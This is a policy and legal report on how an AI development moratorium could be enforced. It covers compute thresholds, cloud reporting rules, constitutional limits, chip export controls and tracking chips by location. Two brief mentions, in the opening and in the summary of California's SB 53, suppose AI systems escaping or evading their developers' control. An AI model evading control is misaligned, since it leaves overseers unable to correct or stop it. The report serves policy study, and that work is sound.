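# How limits on AI development could be enforced, and what enforcement would cost in liberty and legitimacy

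## What a ban on AI development would have to detect and stop

An AI moratorium is a legal halt, temporary or indefinite, on developing artificial intelligence (AI) beyond a stated limit. Its supporters fear that increasingly powerful systems will escape human control. Many of them want the limit set below artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A moratorium could be a national law or a treaty. To enforce either, somebody must be able to detect when a developer is going past the limit and have the power to make that developer stop. The way companies build AI models determines what signs of a violation exist and how easy they are to detect.

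### Training, inference and compute thresholds

Companies build a model by training it. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. They repeatedly run data such as text through the network, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, and change the weights slightly to reduce the error. They then usually refine the model with further training on chosen examples or practice tasks. A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model in this way. Inference is running a trained model, for instance to answer a user's question.

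Both kinds of work need compute, the processing power that comes from AI chips. These are specialized processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that developers use by the thousand in data centers. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. This measure matters to regulators because more compute has tended to produce more capable models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence. Prediction error falls smoothly, along a power law, as developers increase compute, data and model size, so each tenfold increase cuts the error by about the same proportion. Performance on a particular task improves less regularly and can jump suddenly. Developers have acted on the general trend by doubling the compute behind notable models roughly every six months from 2010, a 350-million-fold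 increase in 13 years. The computation that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from spending more on chips.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. The usual figure in American law, 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and his successor revoked in January 2025. A developer could not reach that figure by accident or with a few chips at home. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run in practice gets perhaps 40 percent of that, so a single chip would need nearly 8,000 years. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, which Amazon's cloud business had recently announced when Sastry and colleagues wrote, would need about five months and would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling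 and networking.

In early 2024 no publicly known model had crossed the computing threshold. By July 2026 the threshold probably covered a handful of the largest developers, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), and cheaper computing may bring in more. A moratorium could use a similar threshold as a ceiling, as a draft treaty between the United States and China would.

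### Why proposals regulate compute

Besides compute, AI development needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues, 19 authors from OpenAI, research institutes and universities, argued that compute is by far the easiest of these to govern, because it can be detected and measured, people can be denied access to it, and very few firms produce it. They rated compute high on all four properties and no other input high on any. They did not call for a moratorium, and they disagreed among themselves about which policies were desirable, but later proposals for a halt rely on the same four properties.

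Compute on this scale is detectable because large data centers cover the area of several football fields, need building permits and a power supply, and in most cases are visible in satellite images. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can deny everyone else access to it, and a chip doing one user's work cannot do another's at the same time. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Analysts can express a mix of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same processing power.

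The remaining advantage for enforcement is that the AI chip supply chain runs through a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the advanced ones. TSMC depends on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. The finished chips go to data centers, where a few cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent them to AI developers. Using figures from 2020 to 2023, Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data center graphics processors above 90 percent and TSMC's share of contract manufacturing of advanced chips at about 90 percent. A government with influence over three or four companies could in principle learn where nearly every new AI chip goes.

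Knowledge has none of these properties. Once an algorithm is published, anyone can copy it, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. A model's weights are also a file, which thieves can steal or a company can release, and running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while training took many thousands. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on the use of AI cannot be enough for the most severe risks, since no regulator could find every copy. This matters even more for a moratorium, because work on a forbidden model is large, slow and conspicuous only during training, and an enforcer who misses that stage may not get another chance to stop it.

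This case has weak points, many of which the same paper lists. An owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial building, although in early 2024 nobody had shown this for an AI supercomputer. Developers might learn to spread one training run across many small sites. Some narrow models, in biology for example, could be dangerous at a small fraction of the usual compute, and the 2023 executive order set a threshold a thousand times lower for them. Better algorithms also make any fixed compute limit less effective over time. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take a tenth of that in a little over three years. A limit meant to hold capability constant would have to keep falling, and it would apply to more and more people.

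### The four tasks of enforcement

An enforcer has to find the AI chips, learn what their owners use them for, stop violators at home, and deal with states that don't join the ban.

Enforcers would need to account for nearly all the chips, because a hidden stock large enough for a forbidden training run would make the rest of the system ineffective. New chips are easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories make them. Smugglers and shell companies also have reason to keep sold chips hard to trace.

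Even a complete count of chips would not show what they are being used for. The same hardware trains AI models and runs them, and most of it is used for running them, according to estimates that Sastry and colleagues collected. Satellite images cannot distinguish the two uses, and most large data centers also do computing unrelated to AI. Verification, or checking that another party is keeping to an agreement, therefore requires someone with access to monitor the work and report on it, which exposes developers' trade secrets and their customers' private data. The technical means of checking without exposing this information are immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals all depend on mechanisms that are not yet good enough for governance, including meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

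Stopping a domestic violator looks most like ordinary law enforcement. A government can fine a company, order a cloud provider to cut it off, seize its chips or prosecute its managers. But a court case can take longer than a training run of a few months, and it is hard to decide exactly what to make a crime.

None of those measures applies to a foreign state that refuses to join. Other governments can deny it chips, apply economic pressure or, as a last resort, use force. The United States has tried to deny chips to China with export controls since October 2022. Even well-established treaties are weakest against such states. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) models a "pause button" for AI on the chemical weapons ban, but acknowledges that the ban is hard to enforce against powerful or uncooperative states.

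### Powers in order of intrusion

The powers that governments could use for these tasks differ greatly in how much they intrude on the people subject to them. Reporting intrudes least, because a company hands over facts it already has, such as the size of its training runs. A know-your-customer rule intrudes a little more, because it requires a company to find out who its customers are and report certain ones to the government.

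A government could also track AI chips by keeping a registry of them and requiring location verification, which provides technical evidence of where a chip is without a site visit. This would monitor the chip's owner only indirectly.

Inspections bring outsiders into private buildings. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* combines chip registries with data center certification and challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a site that another party suspects of a violation. Inspectors may see much that is unrelated to the agreement, and the owner has to trust them with it.

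Controlling researchers is a larger step. It includes monitoring them, limiting what they may study or publish, and surveilling their communications. Sastry and colleagues, who are willing to consider strong controls on hardware, write that privacy and freedom of association and thought rightly limit the governance of talent. The only step beyond these measures is force, which ranges from arrest and seizure at home to sabotage or military attack abroad.

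The order is rough. A duty to report every home computer would intrude on more lives than an inspection of ten large data centers, which is why Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing. But the order shows why the dispute over enforcement depends on how much hardware a dangerous model requires. As long as one takes tens of thousands of chips, an enforcer can concentrate on a small number of companies and buildings and leave nearly everyone else alone. If better algorithms reduce that to a few hundred, the enforcer can no longer find violators by counting hardware and has to watch the people who know how to build such a model, or give up. A supporter and a critic of a moratorium can agree about every mechanism and still disagree about how much liberty it would take away, because they expect the hardware requirement to fall that far at different times.

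### What the law requires in December 2026

Existing American law on the most powerful models barely goes beyond the lowest step, reporting. California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026 (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, *Zooming In On AI*, 2026). According to the copy of the statute in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later refinement. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The statute defines that risk as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.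 Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). It uses the same thresholds and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The New York State Senate's bill text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act also forbids large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This condition on development is the closest these laws come to a licence, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the act does not limit what the company may then build.

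Illinois has gone further with Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. As engrossed, before final passage, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gave auditors access to unredacted documents and barred any payment that depended on the result. The auditors check whether a company complies with the act and with its own framework. The act does not prohibit any training runs, so auditors do not look for prohibited ones.

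At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general). The companies agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to test them, an external auditor and an oversight committee of the board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized these terms as "police yourselves". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it also has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors.

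No country appears to have a moratorium on AI development in force. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that bans on superintelligent AI were still bills in the United States and the United Kingdom in September 2026. More than 60 civil society organizations and experts have called for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*).

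American news coverage also uses the word "moratorium" for a federal bar on state AI laws, which would let AI development continue. Congress failed to impose one in 2025, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) recounts. That December, President Trump pursued a similar aim by executive order. Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* describes the order's main parts: a task force to challenge state laws in court, conditions on federal funding, and a call for national legislation that would override state laws. The order does not itself override them.

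## The US rule that would have made cloud companies report large training runs

Cloud companies are well placed to detect large training runs because they record how many chips each customer rents and for how long. In January 2024 the US government proposed that these companies report large training runs by foreign customers. The rule never took effect, but its text details what such a reporting requirement would involve. The proposal also started a dispute about how far a cloud company may look into its customers' work on a government's behalf.

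### From banks to cloud companies

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed extending know-your-customer rules from banking to companies that rent out AI chips. It began with a gap in the export controls on China. Chinese companies could still rent chips through the cloud that they were forbidden to buy, and no law required American cloud companies to check who was renting. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting to China because they thought it would take business away from American companies and push China to build its own capacity. They preferred monitoring, partly because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas an exported chip can't be recalled.

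Egan and Heim also wanted the government to see what the leading developers at home were doing. A compute threshold would determine which customers were covered, and officials would revise it as training methods improved. Cloud companies could apply the threshold using data they already had, because they bill by the chip-hour. For example, a five-month run on 20,000 H100s would appear on the bill as about 70 million chip-hours. The company could convert that into an estimate of roughly 10^26 operations without opening the customer's files. Egan and Heim concluded that such monitoring does not require sacrificing privacy.

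The rule's weak point was evasion. A customer could split one run among several cloud companies or rent through a shell company, and a developer using its own data center would have no cloud company to report it. Egan and Heim wanted cloud companies to share information to catch split runs, and suggested that the scheme might later cover developers' own data centers.

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), the Biden order that introduced the 10^26 threshold, required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests. It also required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and capacity. The order based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure supplies for national defense.

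The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which cloud companies would report training runs by foreign customers. The legal basis for this requirement was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign transactions during a declared emergency, in this case one over cyberattacks from abroad. An AI moratorium that binds American developers would need a different legal basis.

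Until the department set its own conditions, a cloud customer's training run would have been reportable only if it used more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster that fast needs about 100,000 H100s. The customer with 20,000 chips would have passed 10^26 operations after five months, but its cluster would have been too slow for the default conditions to cover the run.

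### What the proposed rule asked for

On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published its proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It combined the new AI reports with an older plan to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. An executive order from the last full day of President Trump's first term had called for these checks because hackers were renting American servers and abandoning them before investigators could catch up.

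The rule would have applied to any American company that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software, including resellers of such services. Foreign subsidiaries were exempt. Foreign resellers were not directly subject to the rule, but American companies would have had to make them follow the same procedures and stop supplying those that refused. A cloud company would have had to collect basic details from every new customer to separate Americans from foreigners. If it verified that a customer and all the customer's main owners were US persons, the rest of the rule would not have applied to that account. It would have had to verify the identity of all other customers and keep the records for two years after an account closed or went out of use.

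A cloud company would have to report a foreign customer's large training run to the bureau within 15 days. According to the regulation's text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, the report would give the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, including the credit card number or cryptocurrency wallet. It would also list the internet protocol (IP) addresses, which identify devices on a network, that the customer used to manage the account, with the date and time of each access. For the training run, the company would report the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, the type of AI chip, how the customer protected the model's weights, and any serious security breaches in the past four years. The bureau could then ask for more information on anything that raised national security concerns. Willful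 violations carried a fine of up to a million dollars and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

The proposal covered large models whose capabilities someone could use in cyberattacks, but it set no numerical threshold and left the technical conditions for the bureau to publish later. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that this definition could take in every sufficiently large model. A cloud company could have had to report a run without being certain about it, because the bureau defined "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability. The bureau would infer such awareness if a company deliberately avoided the facts.

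### Revocation and the export rule of November 2026

AGORA still listed the cloud rule as a proposal in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, and no final version appears to have followed. The identity checks still have their legal basis. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) records the revocation of Biden's order but names the earlier Trump order without describing it as revoked. The Commerce Department could presumably still require cloud companies to verify foreign customers, though the earlier Trump order does not mention training runs.

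The government has replaced compulsory reports from developers with voluntary contact. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) describes an order that gave agencies until August 1, 2026 to design a voluntary framework for contact between developers and the government before a model's release. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order states that its section on the framework does not authorize compulsory licensing of AI development.

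Cloud companies came under export law instead. In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses for AI chip exports worldwide and controlled the weights of some models. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the rule presumed certain cloud services for Chinese customers would lead to an illegal export of such weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew the rule, including the control on weights, in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

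The regulation that replaced it took effect on November 19, 2026, and is the nearest thing to a successor to the cloud proposal. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if it knows that the data center will rent more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit corresponds to roughly 750 of them, which would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore applies to far smaller customers than the 2023 order was meant to cover, but it does not require anyone to report a training run.

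Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that the rule requires suppliers to ask whether a foreign data center serves customers from the restricted countries, and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule also covers customers who train models on behalf of restricted companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says suppliers and data centers may therefore need to know more about their customers' own customers and how the chips are used. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes an exemption based on purpose, under which companies need no license for systems that recommend products or content to consumers but must report that they are using the exemption.

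A court may strike down the rule. The bureau had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it wider powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets that support as a sign that the bureau thought it needed a new law. The rule already binds companies, although Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that the public can comment on it until January 18, 2027.

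### From counting compute to judging a model

The 2024 proposal defined the models of concern partly by technical features and partly by what they could do. A cloud company can count the operations in a training run, but judging whether the model could help someone break into a power station takes more than arithmetic. In *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lisa Lu (2025) reads the proposal as requiring companies to flag training runs by the model's capabilities, with no explanation of who would determine those capabilities or how.

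The text also allows a narrower reading. A model counts if it meets the technical conditions the bureau publishes, and the bureau could have published only a number of operations. But in one of the rule's examples, an American company training a model for a foreign client has to file a report if "new insights about the model's capabilities" give it reason to think the model will meet the conditions. The bureau never published any conditions, so the question was never settled.

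An enforcer has good reasons to want to know about a model's capabilities. A fixed compute limit becomes a worse guide to them as algorithms improve, and the same number of operations can train a general-purpose assistant or a model that only forecasts the weather. According to Lu, policymakers face a choice between what is easy to measure and what corresponds best to the danger.

Judging a model's capabilities requires testing the model or examining its training data, and often the cloud company can do neither. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A cloud company that holds the key can still read the data, but it cannot if the customer chooses to keep the key.

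The data is still exposed while the chips are at work, because a processor normally has to decrypt data before computing with it, and whoever controls the machine could then copy the data from memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent this. The processor works in an isolated area that the cloud company's staff and software cannot enter, and the data stays encrypted everywhere else. Amazon says that its technicians can maintain such a machine only through a short list of commands, none of which gives access to customer data. Google advertises the service specifically for AI work. Microsoft publicly promises that it builds no backdoors, or deliberate ways around its encryption, for any government.

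This protection depends on the hardware and on the company's honesty about it. Even with it, the cloud company still knows everything a usage report needs: who is paying, how many chips the customer is using, for how long, and from which addresses the customer manages them.

### Asking for less

A government could avoid much of the constitutional trouble by not inspecting the contents of training runs. In the Lawfare article *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) suggest that software built into AI chips should record only a few facts, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold, and never the training data. They are hopeful about cooperation because the leading AI companies had already agreed to share safety information and OpenAI's chief executive had asked the Senate for an international agency to verify compute use.

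This answers most objections to a usage report well, but it helps less with capabilities. Bernabei and colleagues would collect, among other things, snapshots of the model's weights, which are usually a developer's most valuable secret and can sometimes reveal parts of the training data. The goodwill of large AI companies in 2024 is also little evidence of how a developer who intends to break a ban would behave.

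Bernabei and colleagues expected some companies to resist, and they left open whether a government could compel them to cooperate. They pointed to 2016, when the FBI demanded that Apple help it unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone but found another way in before the courts could settle the question. Lu accepts mandatory reports of routine usage data from cloud companies, but argues that the Constitution probably forbids the government from going much further.

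### When a cloud company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but not from a private company that looks through its customers' files for its own reasons. Lu therefore needs to show that a cloud company following a monitoring law would be acting as the government's agent.

The closest cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires internet companies to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files for known images, because no law required it to scan. In another case, a court accepted little more than Facebook's statement that it had its own business reason for acting. Lu concedes that companies would not have been government agents under the 2024 cloud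 rule either, because it would have required them to report what they knew but not to search.

The outcome changes if a law orders a cloud company to inspect training data. The government could reply that cloud companies already forbid harmful uses in their terms of service and so have their own reason to inspect. Lu answers that none of the large providers is known to examine the models its customers train, and that a company that starts only because a statute requires it can hardly claim a private motive. This seems right, and it may understate the problem with the 2024 rule. The bureau would have inferred that a company knew what it had deliberately avoided finding out, so a nervous company might have started searching without an explicit order. Courts would then have had to decide whether the threat of penalties amounted to compulsion.

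Even if a court found that the company acts for the government, the search could still be lawful, because the Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches. Regulators can often get a warrant with less justification than the police need. Foreign customers, the only ones the 2024 rule covered, might also have little protection. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to apply the amendment to a search of a foreigner's homes in Mexico. A search of data on American servers differs from that one, but Lu's argument is still stronger for a law that covers Americans, as a moratorium would.

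### Records, contents and consent

The government's next defense would be the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the Supreme Court applied it to the numbers people dial, because callers give those numbers to the telephone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court declined to extend it to mobile phone location records. The Court reasoned that people can hardly live without a phone, and that the phone reveals their movements without any action on their part.

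According to Lu, the government can probably obtain bills, chip-hours and IP addresses without a warrant because they resemble dialed numbers. She compares training data and models to the contents of a call, and argues that *Carpenter* supports protecting them because companies now have to use the cloud much as people have to carry phones, and because customers who encrypt their data show that they expect privacy.

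The comparison with *Carpenter* is a little strained, because that case was about tracking individuals, and a company that rents 20,000 chips has made a deliberate commercial decision. Lu has a simpler argument, which is that a customer who holds the only key has not given the cloud company any readable information, so the third-party doctrine has nothing to apply to. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption alone cannot create a right to privacy, because it works like writing in a foreign language, and the police are free to translate a letter they have lawfully obtained. Lu replies that a key keeps people out in a way that a foreign language does not. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the point. Even if Kerr is right, his argument helps a government that can break the encryption itself more than one that needs to order a company to remove it.

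Customers might also have consented to a search by accepting the cloud company's terms of service, but courts disagree about this. A federal court in California held in 2020 that a Microsoft customer had agreed to scans of his files, while an appeals court had ruled in 2010 that a provider's right to look at emails did not remove the sender's right to privacy. A third court asked whether the terms clearly warned users that the company would help the police. Amazon, Microsoft and Google give no such warning in their current terms, which say that customers control their own data, so Lu doubts that accepting them amounts to consent.

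This is the weakest part of her case, though, because terms of service can change. A law could require every cloud company to announce that it will inspect large training runs, which would give customers clear warning. But if every provider had to impose the same condition, customers might not have a real choice, and a court that cares about voluntary consent might not be satisfied.

### Forcing a company to write code

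Lu's other main argument is one the cloud companies could raise on their own behalf. The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced, though businesses get less protection. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may make them disclose factual and uncontroversial information if the duty is justified and not too burdensome. Lu thinks names, payment details and numbers of operations would easily pass this test. A company's view that a customer's model might be dangerous is closer to an opinion, and courts could demand a stronger justification for requiring it. A government could reduce this problem by publishing a precise checklist, but if companies could fill it in without judgment, the rule would again depend on counts such as the number of operations.

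If the data is encrypted, the company may first have to build a backdoor. Lu calls this compelled speech. Several courts have treated computer code as a form of expression, and she argues that a backdoor would make Amazon or Microsoft contradict its own public promises about privacy. The government would then have to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. National security is a compelling interest, but a backdoor would expose every customer, and the few the government wanted to find could avoid it by adding their own encryption or splitting up their training runs.

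The argument about breadth is persuasive whether or not code counts as speech, but the speech argument is less certain. The court that issued the best-known decision in its favor, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, later withdrew it. Both that case and *Junger v. Daley* (2000) dealt with academics who wanted to publish encryption code for others to read, whereas nobody reads a decryption tool inside a data center. Several legal scholars hold that code of this kind only performs a function and that the First Amendment does not cover it. Car makers write software to meet emissions rules, and few people would say that the rules force them to express a belief about clean air. Lu replies that encryption is part of what cloud companies tell the public about themselves, but a car maker could say the same about its engines.

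Lawmakers might also get the information without ordering anyone to write a decryption tool. They could forbid cloud companies to offer confidential computing for very large training runs unless the customer agreed to an independent test of the model. Or they could require the developer to report, as Executive Order 14110 did for safety test results, and use the cloud company's usage data to check that every developer had done so. Either approach would raise its own objections, and Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, advise lawmakers to prepare for such challenges before they restrict AI development. But a court could accept everything Lu says about backdoors and still uphold either law.

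### A hospital's training run

Suppose a hospital group rents 20,000 H100s for five months to train a model on its patients' records, using confidential computing and holding the encryption keys itself. Few hospitals could afford a run of that size, but a moratorium with a falling compute limit would eventually cover smaller, cheaper runs. A moratorium would have to include an American hospital, although the 2024 rule would have exempted it as a verified US person.

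A usage report would give the government the hospital's name and address, how it pays, the IP addresses its engineers log in from, and the date by which it expects to use about 10^26 operations. Officials would learn that the hospital has a large and expensive AI project, which it might have preferred to keep from competitors, but they would learn nothing about any patient. They also could not tell from the report whether the model reads X-rays or writes computer viruses. The number of chip-hours would not prove that the hospital was training a model, because inference uses the same chips, so the cloud company would have to rely on the contract or on what the hospital told it.

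A capability report would have to describe what the model can do, but the cloud company sees only encrypted data. It could ask the hospital and pass on the answer, though the hospital might lie. It could require the hospital to let someone test the finished model, but by then the training that a moratorium is meant to prevent would be over. Or it could build a way into the protected area and look at the training data, which consists of medical histories. The patients never accepted the cloud company's terms of service, so the argument from consent is especially weak here. The search could also produce a false alarm, because a model trained on records of infections and poisonings may contain information that would interest someone who wanted to make a weapon.

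How much of this a moratorium would need depends on how many exceptions it makes. If it bans every training run above a certain size, a usage report is enough, and the hospital can keep its records private but can't train its model. If it allows large models for medicine, someone has to check that the hospital's model is for medicine.

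## Tracking exported AI chips by location

Reports from cloud companies don't cover chips that the government has lost track of. Someone who buys smuggled chips can train a model in a private data center without anyone reporting it. American export controls made smuggling profitable, because Chinese companies want chips that they can't legally buy. Congress is now close to requiring exporters to track where their AI chips are.

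### How chips reach China

Smuggling usually starts with a legal sale. Erich Grunewald, who studies AI chips at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips lawfully, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000.

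The original seller is rarely liable when a reseller diverts chips. Nvidia and the companies that build servers around its chips are liable only if they knew that the reseller planned to divert them (Avellar and Grunewald 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). American law does apply to the foreign reseller, but the Bureau of Industry and Security has to find the reseller first.

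Nobody has a reliable total for the value of chips smuggled into China, but the reported sums are large. A Financial Times investigation that Transformer cites found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached China in three months. At around $30,000 each, that is more than 30,000 chips, enough for a training run above 10^26 operations in a few months. The office of US Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

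Other figures depend heavily on what the investigators counted. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the nonprofit C4ADS identified only $13.4 million worth of certain Nvidia chips moving along Southeast Asian smuggling routes between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation in two countries. The larger figure covers what Megaspeed bought, not what reached China, and the company denies wrongdoing.

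In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Avellar and Grunewald recount the allegation that the defendants deceived inspectors with dummy servers bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, after the real machines had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. If the charges are true, an inspector who only reads serial numbers can record thousands of chips as present when they have been moved elsewhere.

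### The Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act

The Chip Security Act would make exporters check that their chips have not been diverted. As first drafted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips themselves. Its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered a more flexible version as an amendment to the annual defense bill in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the department a year to require some "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent abroad, after studying which ones work.

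That mechanism could be a location check by response time or a regular audit at the buyer's site. An American company that keeps control of its chips abroad could instead attest that all of them are accounted for. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require companies in the supply chain to supply those details and report any chip whose location they can't confirm. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States or to chips designed for uses other than data centers.

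The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bureau would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The bureau's cost is small because companies would do most of the tracking.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), or S. 4456, deals with the earlier decision of whether a chip may go to China at all. As introduced in April 2026, it would require a license for every export of advanced AI chips to companies based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba. The government would have to refuse licenses for chips with a "total processing performance" of 21,000 or more. An H100 scores about 16,000 on this measure. For chips first sold after January 1, 2026, the threshold would be 4,800, less than a third of an H100's score.

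Weaker chips could still be exported, but only after the Commerce Department had sent the application to two congressional committees and waited at least 30 days. The department would have to certify, among other things, that the buyer does not support the military or intelligence services of one of these countries and that the sale won't reduce the American lead in processing power. S. 4456 also requires "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to keep the buyer to its promises. These would presumably include a way of knowing where the chips are, though the bill contains no duty to track them.

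The House version goes further by letting Congress use the 30 days to block a sale by joint resolution, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. A president can veto such a resolution, so Congress would normally need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the president wanted.

Neither bill was law on December 5, 2026, but both were close. The House committee had approved the Chip Security Act unanimously in March, and the Senate had put both bills into its version of the defense bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on December 3 the last committee chairman whose consent they needed agreed to include them in the final package. Congress still has to pass that package, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.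 Negotiators made few changes to the two bills. The ban on the strongest chips, which had no end date in S. 4456, now lasts at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act has gained provisions against Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers.

### Measuring distance by response time

The location check that supporters and critics discuss most measures how long an AI chip takes to answer a message. The chip contains a secret key that identifies it. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip an unpredictable message, and the chip signs it with the key and returns it. The signature shows which chip answered. Because no signal travels faster than light, the server can use the response time to calculate the chip's maximum distance.

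A signal in optical fiber covers about 200,000 km a second. If the reply arrives after a time *t*, the signal has gone out and back, so the chip's distance *d* can be no more than

*d* = 200,000 km/s × *t* / 2.

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 km away. The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

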